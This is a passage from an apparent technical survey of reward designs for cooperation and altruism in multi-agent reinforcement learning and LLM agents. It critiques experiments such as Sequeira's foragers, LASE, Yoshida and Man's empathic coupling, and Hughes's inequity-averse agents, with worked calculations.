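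The agents learn separately, using Dyna-Q. Each builds a model of the world from its experience and uses it to update its value estimates. Each agent treats the other as part of the environment, so the learning method does not take the companion's welfare into account. The learning rate is 0.3, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agents explore less over time. Both agents always have the same weights, and the outer search picks the weights that give the pair the highest total fitness.

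The single-food problem has food only in the third column. After each meal, the program puts the agent that ate at the top of the first column and the other at the top of the eighth. The agent that just ate therefore starts closer to the food and can keep winning. If both try to eat at once, neither succeeds. The equal-resource problem adds a second food source in the sixth column. The stronger-agent problem has one food source, and both agents start in the eighth column, but Agent 1 gets the food whenever both try to eat.

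Sequeira and colleagues ran each problem 100 times for 100,000 steps and compared the best weights with food reward alone.

| Problem | Total fitness with food reward only | Total fitness with the best weights | Best weights for food, external, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single food | −4,029.9 | 2,355.8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Equal resources | 13,629.1 | 13,969.9 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 |
| Stronger agent | 441.7 | 8,019.2 | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 |

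The social signals made a large difference when there was one food source and hardly any (2.5%) when there were two, as one would expect if their main effect is to make the agents share.

The different weights may reflect when the agents meet. In the single-food problem, the agent that ate last reaches the food before its companion. The external signal is zero until the companion arrives, so only the internal signal can reward the agent for waiting. In the stronger-agent problem, the two agents can arrive together and the external signal applies at once, which may be why its weight is twice that of the internal signal. But Sequeira and colleagues report only the best weights for each problem, so other combinations might have worked almost as well.

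Their explanation of the equal-resource weights is hard to reconcile with the numbers. They say the agents ignore one social signal and attend more to the reward from eating. The internal signal does have a weight of zero, but the external one has a weight of 0.80, four times that of food. They also conclude that agents learn to disregard each other's needs when food is plentiful, which is an odd description of agents with such a large social weight.

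The weight may matter less than it seems, because the external signal is almost always zero if the agents go to different food sources. An agent that gets only a reward of 0.20 for every meal should behave much like one that gets 1. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the signal is useful early on, when both agents may compete for the same food because they have not discovered the other source. That is plausible and would fit the small gain in fitness.

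### What the winner gives up

The totals for the pair do not show which agent loses food by sharing, but the single-food map allows an estimate. If the agents can move between branches only through the bottom corridor, the agent that ate last needs six moves to reach the food and one step to eat it. The other agent needs nine moves and one step. An agent that always eats when it arrives can therefore eat every 7 steps, and its companion never reaches the food in time.

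Over 100,000 steps, the winner eats about 14,300 meals. The other agent becomes hungry after 30 steps and then loses 0.15 per step, or about 15,000 in all. If they take turns, the nearer agent waits three steps for the other to arrive and eat. One of them then eats every 10 steps, so each eats every 20, soon enough to avoid hunger.

| | Agent that would win | Agent that would lose | Both together |
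|---|---|---|---|
| One keeps all the food | 14,300 | −15,000 | −700 |
| They take turns | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

When the agents take turns, the winner gives up about 9,300 and the loser gains about 20,000. The winner gets something back because the other agent also gives way, but one meal every 20 steps never makes up for one every 7. This agent never recovers everything it gives up by sharing, contrary to what Sequeira and colleagues' paraphrase of de Waal suggests.

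Greater patience would not change the winner's choice. Suppose it has just reached the food and values only meals, with a discount factor of 0.9. Eating now and every 7 steps afterwards is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9^{7}} \approx 1.92$$

If it waits, the other agent eats three steps later, and its own next meal comes ten steps after that. It then eats every 20 steps, which is worth

$$\frac{0.9^{13}}{1-0.9^{20}} \approx 0.29$$

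Raising the discount factor towards 1 narrows the ratio, but eating every 7 steps remains better because the repayment is too small as well as delayed.

With the social signals, taking turns becomes worth more than eating alone. When the weights are one third, the agent that ate most recently gains a third of a point from another meal and loses a third for taking it, so eating alone is worth about zero. Waiting earns a third of a point on each of three steps, then two thirds when the other agent eats, so the agent can learn to wait from rewards it receives while waiting. Taking turns is worth about 1.68, nearly all of it from intrinsic reward.

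An agent that did not know its role in advance would also do better with the social signals. With an even chance of winning or losing the contest for food, it could expect about −350, compared with 5,000 from taking turns. It would prefer the contest only if its chance of winning were above 68%. This is a reason to choose a reward that includes the social signals before the roles are known, but the eventual winner would have no selfish reason to keep that reward.

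Sequeira and colleagues say that their social agents outperform selfish ones "with little impact in their individual fitness", but their results do not establish this because they publish no individual totals. The estimate suggests that the average agent does much better, but the winner loses almost two thirds of its fitness.

These are upper estimates that leave out exploration and mistakes. The selfish pairs scored −4,030 rather than −700, and the social pairs scored 2,356 rather than 10,000. The social pairs were therefore far from taking turns regularly.

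Part of the shortfall might come from the reward itself, which can lead an agent to wait too long. The weights that help a pair could also be disastrous for an agent on its own. If a forager with these weights ate once and then lost its companion, it would remain the last to have eaten, so it could earn a third of a point per step by standing at the food. Hunger would take away only 0.05 per step. Eating again would bring no net reward and send the forager back to the start, so it would earn more by going hungry beside the food, even though no other agent would benefit.

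In the stronger-agent problem, a meal takes 10 steps from the shared starting point, so 10,000 meals are possible. The social pairs' score of 8,019 comes fairly close. If Agent 1 took every meal, the total would be about −5,000. The selfish pairs scored 442, so the weaker agent must have got some of the food even without social rewards.

### How far the model goes

The model demonstrates that an immediate reward for restraint can make two separate learners share. It doesn't show how such a reward could arise, because Sequeira and colleagues wrote the rule about who should hold back. They gave the agents a reliable record of who ate last, and the search only set three weights. (Other researchers have since let evolution shape a network that produces the reward.)

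On the same map, the pair would do better than under their rule if each agent ate twice before giving way. Two meals would then take 17 steps instead of 20, raising the combined total to about 11,800 without either agent going hungry. But the social signals penalise the second meal, and an agent that observes only whether it ate last cannot count its meals anyway.

No term in the reward depends on repayment either, so an agent gets the same reward for holding back whether or not its companion later gives way. Suppose a forager with these weights meets one that gets reward only for food. The first waits, the second arrives and eats, and from then on the second can eat every 7 steps while the first starves. Sequeira and colleagues reported results only for pairs with identical weights, so their results cannot show whether foragers like the first would survive among selfish ones.

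They do say that the optimised reward can be seen as stable in a population of siblings. Family ties would make it easier for selection to favour restraint. On the estimates above, the loser gains about 2.15 times what the winner gives up, just over the factor of two that Hamilton's rule requires for full siblings. But the estimates are idealised, and a search that gives both agents the same weights is closer to breeding identical twins than siblings.

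### A population of 100

Three years later, the group tried a different social reward in a larger population. In *The Influence of Social Display in Competitive Multiagent Learning* (2014), Sequeira, Melo and Paiva removed the map and gave 100 agents a choice between eating and doing nothing at each step. If more than a certain share of the population tried to eat at once, none of them ate. An agent that did not eat went from full to almost hungry, and then to hungry.

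Each agent also had some chance of meeting another, picked at random. The first agent got a social reward of 1 if the other was not hungry on the next step, −1 if the other was hungry, and 0 if there was no meeting. Because this reward depends on the other agent's condition, regardless of who caused it, it is closer to pure altruism than to warm glow, whereas the 2011 signals reward specific acts.

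Sequeira and colleagues varied the weight on the social reward from 0 to 0.8, with the rest going to the agent's own fitness. They also varied the chance of a meeting and the share of agents that could eat. They report 3,300 different populations, although the values they list give only 550 combinations.

When half the population could eat at once, a larger social weight raised both the average fitness and the fitness of the most successful agent. Both were highest when the social weight was 0.8 and agents met someone at every step. A typical agent in these populations ate when hungry, did nothing when full, and otherwise mixed the two.

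Inequality grew as well. Populations were most equal when agents cared only about their own fitness or never met, but these populations also did poorly on average. The gain in average fitness largely disappeared when far fewer or far more than half the agents could eat. When food was scarce, the social reward still helped the most successful agent, but the average agent gained little or nothing.

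Sequeira and colleagues explain the inequality as a kind of status. Well-fed agents become a source of reward for those that meet them, so some agents learn to go without while others keep eating. The way fitness is calculated may also contribute. The agents that choose to eat split one unit of fitness equally, so an agent eating alone gains 1, while 50 eating together gain 0.02 each. A few agents can therefore reach very high fitness by eating while most others abstain.

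The learning rule may add to this. After each action $a$ in an observed situation $z$, the agent changes the probability of choosing it again by

$$p(a \mid z) \leftarrow p(a \mid z) + \alpha r$$

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An agent that skips a meal and happens to meet a well-fed companion becomes more likely to skip meals, even if its restraint had nothing to do with the companion's condition. One that eats before the same meeting becomes more likely to eat. Small early differences between agents could harden into habits this way, with some eating regularly and others rarely. This is a failure of credit assignment that happens to coordinate the group.

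The rule also uses only the immediate reward $r$, with no estimate of future reward, although Sequeira and colleagues describe their agents as trading immediate benefit for long-term social welfare. An agent therefore cannot learn to skip a meal now for the sake of more food later. It can learn restraint only from the reward it receives on that step, including the reward for seeing another agent fed.

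## Making another agent's gain part of one's own reward

In Sequeira and colleagues' population of 100, an agent got a reward for meeting a companion that was not hungry. A more general method gives each agent a share of what the others gain. A programmer can measure that gain in payoffs, such as apples or points, or in internal states, such as hunger. The choice matters because an apple adds the same payoff whoever eats it but relieves a hungry agent more than a full one.

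### Sharing payoffs

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the reward of agent $i$ in a group of $n$ as

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own payoff and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to the average payoff of the others. A selfish agent has a $\lambda$ of 0. When $\lambda$ is 1, the agent values the others' average gain as much as its own, and when $\lambda$ is negative, its reward rises as their average payoff falls.

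In the donation game, helping now changes the helper's total reward by $\lambda b - c$, so it pays immediately, whatever the other party does, if

$$\lambda b > c$$

With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, $\lambda$ must exceed one third. Some papers instead use weights that add up to 1, $\alpha$ for the agent itself and $1-\alpha$ for the other. The other's weight must then exceed one quarter, which is the same threshold because one quarter is a third of the agent's own weight of three quarters.

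The product $\lambda b$ serves as the intrinsic reward $h$, but it depends on how much the recipient gains. An agent with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 will give up 1 if another agent gains 3, but not if the other gains only 1.5. An agent with a fixed reward of 1.5 per favour will give up 1 in both cases, and would do so even if the other gained nothing. In Andreoni's terms, payoff sharing is pure altruism and the fixed reward is warm glow.

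The agent receives the shared reward when the other party benefits, which can be some time after the agent helps. In Cleanup, an agent removes waste, an apple grows some time later, and another agent picks it later still. If the benefit takes $k$ steps to arrive, the condition becomes $\lambda\gamma^k b > c$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a $\lambda$ of 1, the limit is ten steps, the same as for a guaranteed repayment. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, it is three. Payoff sharing thus removes the risk that the recipient will not repay the favour, but discounting and the credit assignment problem remain.

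### Stag hunts and social value orientation

Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer tried payoff sharing in 2017 on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a stag is worth 10, split equally, and a hare is worth 1, as in the grid version that Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) use in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. A selfish hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that its partner will do the same is above 1 in 5. If each also counts the other's payoff with weight $\lambda$, the required chance is

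$$q > \frac{1}{5(1+\lambda)}$$

With a $\lambda$ of 1, a 1 in 10 chance is enough, so hunters who start out doubtful are more likely to end up hunting together. According to the summary in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that sharing makes learners more likely to reach the good equilibrium. This is an easier problem than the donation game, in which selfish donors always have a reason to stop helping. Once both hunters are after the stag, even selfish ones have no reason to abandon it.

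Psychologists measure something like $\lambda$ in people, called social value orientation, by having them divide resources between themselves and others. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that this orientation correlates with cooperation in a sequential social dilemma, and uses it to make language models play more like people.

Kevin McKee and colleagues brought the concept to learning agents in 2020. They gave each agent a preference for how reward should be divided between itself and others, and studied populations whose members had different preferences. Unlike an agent with a positive $\lambda$, which always gains when others do, these agents may lose reward when others get too much.

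Wei and colleagues combine concern for others' payoffs with a preference for equality. They apply their formula to each agent's discounted return instead of its reward at each step, because agents in Cleanup and Harvest rarely get apples at the same moment. In both games, their agents collected more in total and shared it more evenly than selfish agents did.

### The lazy-agent problem

Rewarding every agent with the group's total gives them all the same goal and so removes the dilemma, but they still have to learn how to reach it. Du and colleagues explain that this is hard because a single team reward does not show whose action earned it. An agent that stands still while a teammate picks apples gets rewarded for standing still. If the harvests of seven agents vary independently and by the same amount, each agent's own harvest accounts for only one seventh of the variation in its reward,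 and the rest is noise to that agent. Researchers call an agent that learns to contribute little under such a reward a lazy agent.

A group reward can also give agents a good reason to be lazy. In Kong and colleagues' grid stag hunt, a hunter leaves the map after its first catch and gets no share of anything the others catch afterwards, so each group-rewarded hunter gains by letting the others go first. Kong and colleagues think their group-rewarded agents did poorly there because they put off hunting until the last few steps and missed the chance to catch a stag together.

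*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* reports an experiment in Cleanup in which seven agents, each with its own neural network, learned from the sum of everyone's rewards in episodes of 100 steps. The group's harvest levelled off at about 40 apples per episode. Only two agents learned to harvest, while the other five cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, was near 0.8.

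The paper's alternative adds up the logarithms of the agents' expected returns, $V$. Agent $i$ maximises

$$J_i = \log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

where $\alpha$ does the work of $\lambda$. Raising an agent's return from 2 to 3 adds 0.41 to this sum, but raising it from 20 to 21 adds only 0.05, so the poorest agents count for most. With an $\alpha$ of 1, the group reached about 120 apples, divided fairly evenly. The summed reward would also have rated 120 apples three times as highly as 40. It therefore pointed the agents in the right direction, and they failed because they could not learn from it.

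Even with logarithms, groups with an $\alpha$ of 0.7 collected the most apples, and fully altruistic groups, with an $\alpha$ of 1, did worst. The harvest also dropped at 0.2, where agents had too little reason to clean. Apples grew back so quickly in this version that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so the best value could well be different when food is scarce.

The logarithm also changes whom an agent will help. Suppose both players in the donation game start with 2 points, so that every payoff is positive. Helping a partner that also helps is then worthwhile if $\alpha$ is above 0.16, but helping one that doesn't requires an $\alpha$ above 0.76. When $\alpha$ is between these values, an agent will help a helper but not a free-rider, because unreturned help would leave it poorer than its partner.

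### Altruists among selfish partners

With plain payoff sharing, an agent whose $\lambda$ is above one third helps everyone, including partners that never help anyone. When Kong and colleagues put one group-rewarded agent into Cleanup with three selfish learners, the group-rewarded agent did all the cleaning and got no apples. Raising $\lambda$ cannot fix this, because $\lambda$ does not depend on how the partner behaves.

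Kong and colleagues' own method, LASE, makes generosity conditional. Each agent gives away part of its reward, and whatever it gives, it loses. If $w^{ji}$ is the share that agent $j$ gives to agent $i$, then agent $i$ learns from

$$r_i^{\text{total}} = \sum_j w^{ji} r_j$$

which includes the share it keeps for itself. To set the gifts, agent $i$ estimates how valuable the current situation is to itself given what everyone has just done, $Q_i(a)$. It compares this with the value it expected before partner $j$ acted:

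$$w^{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a) - \sum_{a_j'} \hat\pi_j(a_j')\, Q_i(a_{-j}, a_j')}{(N-1)\,(\max Q_i - \min Q_i)}$$

The sum runs over every action the partner could have taken, with the other agents' actions $a_{-j}$ held fixed. $\hat\pi_j$ is the agent's prediction of how likely each of these actions was, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the same actions. Suppose one of four agents puts the value at 10 if a partner cleans, 6 if it stands still and 4 if it harvests, and considers all three equally likely, so it expects 6.67. If the partner cleans, the partner receives $3.33 / (3 \times 6)$, or 18.5%, of the agent's reward. If the partner harvests, the result is negative and the partner receives nothing.

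In LASE, unlike in payoff sharing, the giver gets no reward for the partner's gain. Instead, it rewards the partner for being useful, so a helper promptly receives reward from the agents it helped.

Under this formula, an agent should give nothing to a partner that always cleans if it correctly predicts the cleaning, because the partner never does better than expected. In practice, a LASE agent still gave more to a partner programmed always to clean than to one programmed always to harvest, perhaps because the agent's predictions were imperfect. When Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with equal probabilities, agents in Cleanup gave away 46% of their reward instead of 35%, and performance fell only slightly.

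In a repeated donation game where the helper gives up 0.2 and the recipient gains 1.2, two LASE agents each learned to help about 93% of the time, while two selfish learners stopped helping. In Cleanup, a single LASE agent among three selfish ones got one of them to clean. The group's total reward was about the same as with the group-rewarded agent, but the LASE agent, unlike the group-rewarded one, also ate apples.

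When all four agents in Cleanup used LASE, one did all the cleaning, picked no apples and got most of the gifts. Kong and colleagues report an equality score (1 minus the Gini coefficient) of 0.80, against 0.50 for group-rewarded agents, which collected more in total. The score must include the gifts, since a group in which one of four members has nothing cannot score above 0.75. If the gifts are only a learning signal and not food, the cleaner learns to keep cleaning even though it gets nothing to eat.

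### Language models trained on moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used shared payoffs to train a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat or another copy of itself. The payoffs are those of the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, with one point added to each.

Their "utilitarian" reward is the sum of both players' points, so $\lambda = 1$. Cooperating raises that sum by 2 whatever the opponent does. Their "deontological" reward is a penalty for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. Like the social signals of the 2011 foragers, it depends on the act, not the points. It doesn't penalise retaliation, whereas the utilitarian reward is higher for cooperating even with an opponent who always defects.

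The models learned strategies that fitted their moral rewards. Moral training could also undo a selfish strategy a model had learned earlier, and some strategies carried over to other simple games. To stop the model from repeating text about the prisoner's dilemma from its training data, the prompt called the options "action1" and "action2". But the prompt also asked which action would "achieve the highest possible score in points". When the opponent always defects, the utilitarian reward trains the model to answer that question incorrectly. It is hard to tell whether such a model has come to value the other player's points or has learned to interpret the question differently.

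An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, object that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general principle. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ambiguous moral scenarios and rewarded its reasoning as well as its decision. Its alignment score (maximum 1) on unseen scenarios rose by 0.757 with utilitarian training and by 0.450 with deontological training. This is better evidence of generalisation, but another language model had decided which action each moral theory favours, so the score measures agreement with that model. The trained model also had nothing of its own at stake, so the test does not show whether it would accept a loss.

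*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used examples instead of rewards. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices calculated from economic formulas, either for a selfish agent or for *homo moralis*, an agent that gives some weight $\kappa$ to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. In the donation game, *homo moralis* helps if $\kappa b > c$. This is the same threshold as for payoff sharing, although the formula has no term for the other party's welfare.

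Language models may also cooperate without such training because they learn from human text, but this cooperation seems fragile. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that they often abandoned moral behaviour when it reduced their own payoff. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on each model's own payoff made initially cooperative models opportunistic. Newer models may behave differently.

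### Linking internal states

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) starts from experiments in which one capuchin had food and another, behind a mesh, had none. In the paper's simplest simulation, an agent called the Possessor can either eat or pass food to the Partner, which can take no action. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

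The agents have no points to collect. Each has a drive, $D$, which measures how far its body is from its ideal state. It is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The Possessor's reward is proportional to the reduction in drive:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

To link the two agents, Yoshida and Man add half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

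Feeding a hungry Partner now lowers $D$ by about 1.47. A well-fed Possessor that doesn't eat takes a 10% risk that its own drive will rise by 2.94, an expected loss of 0.29. Any weight above 0.1 would make sharing worthwhile in terms of immediate reward. Yoshida and Man tested the Possessor with and without this link, and with and without information about the Partner's energy.

| | Possessor cannot see the Partner's energy | Possessor can see it |
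|---|---|---|
| Only its own drive counts | Rarely shares | Rarely shares |
| The Partner's drive counts too | Shares often, whether or not the Partner is hungry | Shares mainly when the Partner is hungry |

Only the linked agents kept both parties alive for long. Information about the Partner's hunger made their help more precise, but had no such effect without the link. This follows from the design, because eating is always best for the Possessor's own energy, so an unlinked Possessor has no reason to do anything else even when it knows the Partner is hungry. The simulation is still useful for separating noticing a need from having a motive to meet it, a distinction also seen in the rats whose insula was active for a trapped stranger they did not release.

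In a second world, the Possessor had to fetch food from the far end of a corridor. In a third, both agents moved freely and could have accidents that left them unable to move. Again, only linked agents helped. In the third world, even a selfish agent might gain from a habit of mutual rescue, but accidents happened about once in 2,000 steps and the discount factor was 0.99. A future rescue was therefore worth, on average, less than 5% of an immediate one, leaving a selfish agent with very little reward to learn from.

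Linking drives has two advantages over a fixed reward for each favour. The Possessor loses as much reward when the Partner becomes hungry as it gains by feeding the Partner, so it cannot gain overall by letting the Partner go hungry and then feeding it. The reward can also increase with the Partner's need. In the later worlds, energy varied continuously and the drive was the square of the distance between energy and its ideal value, 0. A meal that raises energy from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers the drive by 0.09, nine times as much as one that raises it from −0.1 to 0.

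The design gives the Possessor no way to escape the Partner's distress, so feeding the Partner is the only way to relieve it. In people, the option to escape can affect whether they help. Many of the women who saw Elaine as different from themselves stopped helping once they were free to leave. An agent with a linked drive might also leave if doing so broke the link.

### Guilt with a measured weight

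Most researchers choose $\lambda$ by hand, as Yoshida and Man did with their weight of 0.5, or by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it using data from 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. The participants regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah defined guilt as how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Their estimate was 1.118.

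They then gave this weight to two learning agents that took turns choosing for both. If the decider gambled and its partner got less than the lottery's average, the decider's reward was

$$r_{\text{decider}} - w \times (\text{lottery average} - r_{\text{partner}})$$

A typical lottery paid 15 points above or below its average, so with a $w$ of 1.118, the expected penalty for gambling was about 8.4 points. A decider should gamble only if the lottery's average exceeded the safe payoff by more than that.

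| Weight on guilt | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 (estimated from people) | 46% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48% |

The calibration cannot explain the agents' close match with people. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from about −13 to 16, including no guilt at all. The units also differ, since the estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome, whereas the agents' weight multiplies the size of the partner's shortfall in money. Each weight also had only one training run. The experiment does show that a penalty for harming a partner makes agents more cautious, and that the size of the penalty matters a great deal. As Mehta and Shah acknowledge, it does not test delayed credit assignment.

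### Helping without knowing the goal

Payoff sharing, linked drives and guilt all require the helper to know what is good for the other agent. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried to avoid this requirement by rewarding the helper for increasing the other agent's options, because most goals are easier to reach when more options are open.

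They measure options in three ways. The simplest is to count the states the other agent, which they call the leader, could reach within $n$ steps. The second is the entropy of where it will be after $n$ steps, which also takes into account how likely each state is:

$$H = -\sum_s P(s)\log P(s)$$

This is 1.39 if the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four places, and 0 if it can end up in only one. The third measure, which takes the least compute, is the entropy of the leader's next action.

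In one test, the leader's apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, even though they had no information about the apple. In another test, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few options. Those that looked further ahead kept out of the way. The formula rewards helpers for protecting the leader's options, which does not always help the leader.

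In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader did about as well with a helper trained to increase the leader's options as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained to increase the leader's options protected it from its pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's options change at every step, while its reward changes mainly when it is caught. Helpers can therefore learn more easily from the leader's options, which give them a prompt signal, than from its reward.

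These helpers had no tasks of their own, so they gave up nothing by helping. The experiments test whether an agent can work out how to be useful, but not whether it would sacrifice anything to help.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

An observer cannot determine an agent's $\lambda$ from seeing it help in one situation. If a donor gives up 1 unit of reward so that its partner gains 3, it might have a $\lambda$ of 0.5, or it might have a $\lambda$ of 0 and get a private reward of 1.5 from the act of giving. Helping yields a net reward of 0.5 in both cases. The observer can distinguish them only by seeing how the donor treats partners who gain more or less from the same help.

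| Benefit to the partner | Net reward if λ is 0.5 | Net reward if giving is privately worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

The altruist refuses the first partner, while the donor who enjoys giving helps all three. In work first released in 2025, Villin and Dimitrakakis turned this idea into a theorem for agents that act over many steps, where the observer doesn't know what any of them wants.

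Watching a single group leaves the private rewards uncertain, even if the observer already knows every agent's $\lambda$. This is because adding a potential leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged (the reward-shaping result), so the observer cannot tell from behaviour whether one is there. Watching a different group helps because the partners' actions are part of each agent's environment. If the new partners behave differently enough, an added potential that made no difference in the first group would change the agent's behaviour in the second, so the observer can rule it out.

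A wrong guess about $\lambda$ fails for a similar reason. In one group, the observer could compensate for it by also misjudging what the agent or its partners want, but the same compensation would have to work with other partners, who want different things. If the observer sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups, it can determine every $\lambda$ exactly and the private rewards up to a constant. For a two-player game, three agents are enough if they play in all three possible pairs.

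The theorem assumes that agents know what the others want, play close to their best, and give everyone the same weight. People often break the last assumption by favouring their own group. If someone helps a teammate but not a stranger, an observer might wrongly conclude that the stranger needed less help.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested methods for estimating altruism in simulated three-player games. On a scale where a random guess has an error of 1, their best method had an error of 0.024 when it used several groups and 0.352 when it used one group with the same total amount of data. A second method had an error of only 0.059 with one group, but was less reliable with four players.

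The researchers also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time. One chef was rewarded for cooking, one for delivering meals, and one for both. After inferring these rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an artificial partner whose $\lambda$ they could set. When they inferred the rewards from all three pairs of chefs, making the partner more altruistic by raising $\lambda$ reliably benefited the remaining chef. When they used an older inference method with only one pair, raising $\lambda$ didn't help the chef and sometimes harmed it, because the partner worked hard for things the chef did not want.

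## Inequity aversion as an immediate signal

In Cleanup, an agent that shares the payoffs of others is rewarded for removing waste only when they benefit, which can be much later. A gap in payoffs appears sooner. If one agent eats in the field while the others clean, it has a higher payoff than they do from its first apple, although the damage from not cleaning takes many steps to build up. A penalty for unequal payoffs therefore reaches the agent while it is still eating. Hughes and colleagues built such agents in 2018 and describe the penalty as an "early warning system" for dilemmas in which the harm comes later.

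### The Fehr–Schmidt model

The penalty comes from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It fits people's choices in many laboratory games. In a dictator game, for example, most people give away between 10% and 50% of their money, where a selfish player would give nothing. If $r_i$ is the payoff of player $i$ in a group of $N$, the player's utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

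The weight $\alpha$ applies to having less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and $\beta$ to having more (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the two to envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ in most people, though later evidence is mixed.

With two players, the model amounts to payoff sharing with a weight that depends on who is ahead. A player who is ahead has utility $(1-\beta)r_i + \beta r_j$, so it gains when the other player gains. A player who is behind has utility $(1+\alpha)r_i - \alpha r_j$, so it loses when the other player gains.

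In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, if the other party helps, helping gives both parties 2, while refusing gives the agent 3 and the other party −1. This gap of 4 reduces the value of refusing to $3 - 4\beta$, so helping is better if $\beta$ is above one quarter. If the other party refuses, helping is worth $-1 - 4\alpha$ and refusing is worth 0. An inequity-averse agent therefore helps only a partner that also helps, whereas a payoff sharer with a large enough weight helps everyone. Two agents that never help each other have no reason to change, because their payoffs are equal.

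### Adding up rewards over time

The formula assumes that everyone gets a single payoff at the same moment. In Harvest, one agent may eat at step 10 and another at step 14, and a comparison at each step would register inequality twice even though they end up equal. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade, which they call smoothed reward traces:

$$e_j^t = d\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

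Here $d$ is the fraction of the trace that carries over to the next step. (They write it as the discount factor times a second constant.) Agent $i$ then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\,\text{ahead}_i^t$$

Here $\text{behind}_i^t$ is the average amount by which the other $N-1$ agents' traces exceed agent $i$'s, counting agents with lower traces as zero. Similarly, $\text{ahead}_i^t$ is the average amount by which agent $i$'s trace exceeds theirs, counting agents with higher traces as zero.

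The last term of the published equation has a misprint. Both traces carry the index $j$, so the term compares the other agent with itself. The version here follows the paper's statement of the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which subtracts $j$'s payoff from $i$'s.

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an $\alpha$ of 5 and a $\beta$ of 0.05. Even such a small $\beta$ matters because the traces multiply its effect. Suppose $d$ is 0.9, no one in a group of five has eaten, and one agent now eats an apple.

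| Steps after the apple | Eater's trace | Eater's penalty for being ahead | Each other agent's penalty for being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.017 | 0.44 |
| All steps together | | 0.5 | 12.5 |

If the others still have nothing, the eater loses half the apple's value. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 it would lose the full value, so an agent ahead of everyone would have no reason to eat.

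### The 2018 experiments

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with a standard deep-learning method, A3C, and compared them with groups that learned only from their own apples. These ordinary learners failed to cooperate in either Cleanup or Harvest.

In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead led two of the five agents to clean steadily, and the group collected far more apples. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning reduces the penalty for being ahead because it produces apples for others to eat. Aversion to being behind didn't help in this way, because it gave agents a reason to fine those that ate, and fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

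In Harvest the results were reversed. Aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. The penalty depends on who happens to be near apples, so it is a noisy signal of overharvesting. Aversion to being behind helped much more. One agent with it was enough to keep the apples growing, because that agent fined others that took too many.

Given the numbers above, firing loses the agent 1 point and puts it 1 point further behind the other three, a total loss of 38.5 over time. It also removes the penalty for being behind the target, which is 12.5 for each apple of the target's lead. An agent should therefore fire once its target is just over three apples ahead, even if the fine deters no one.

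This way of cooperating uses up a lot of reward. Each hit takes a total of 51 points from the two agents, as much as they would get from eating 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that groups in Harvest lost so much to fines that their total reward rose much less than the number of apples they ate.

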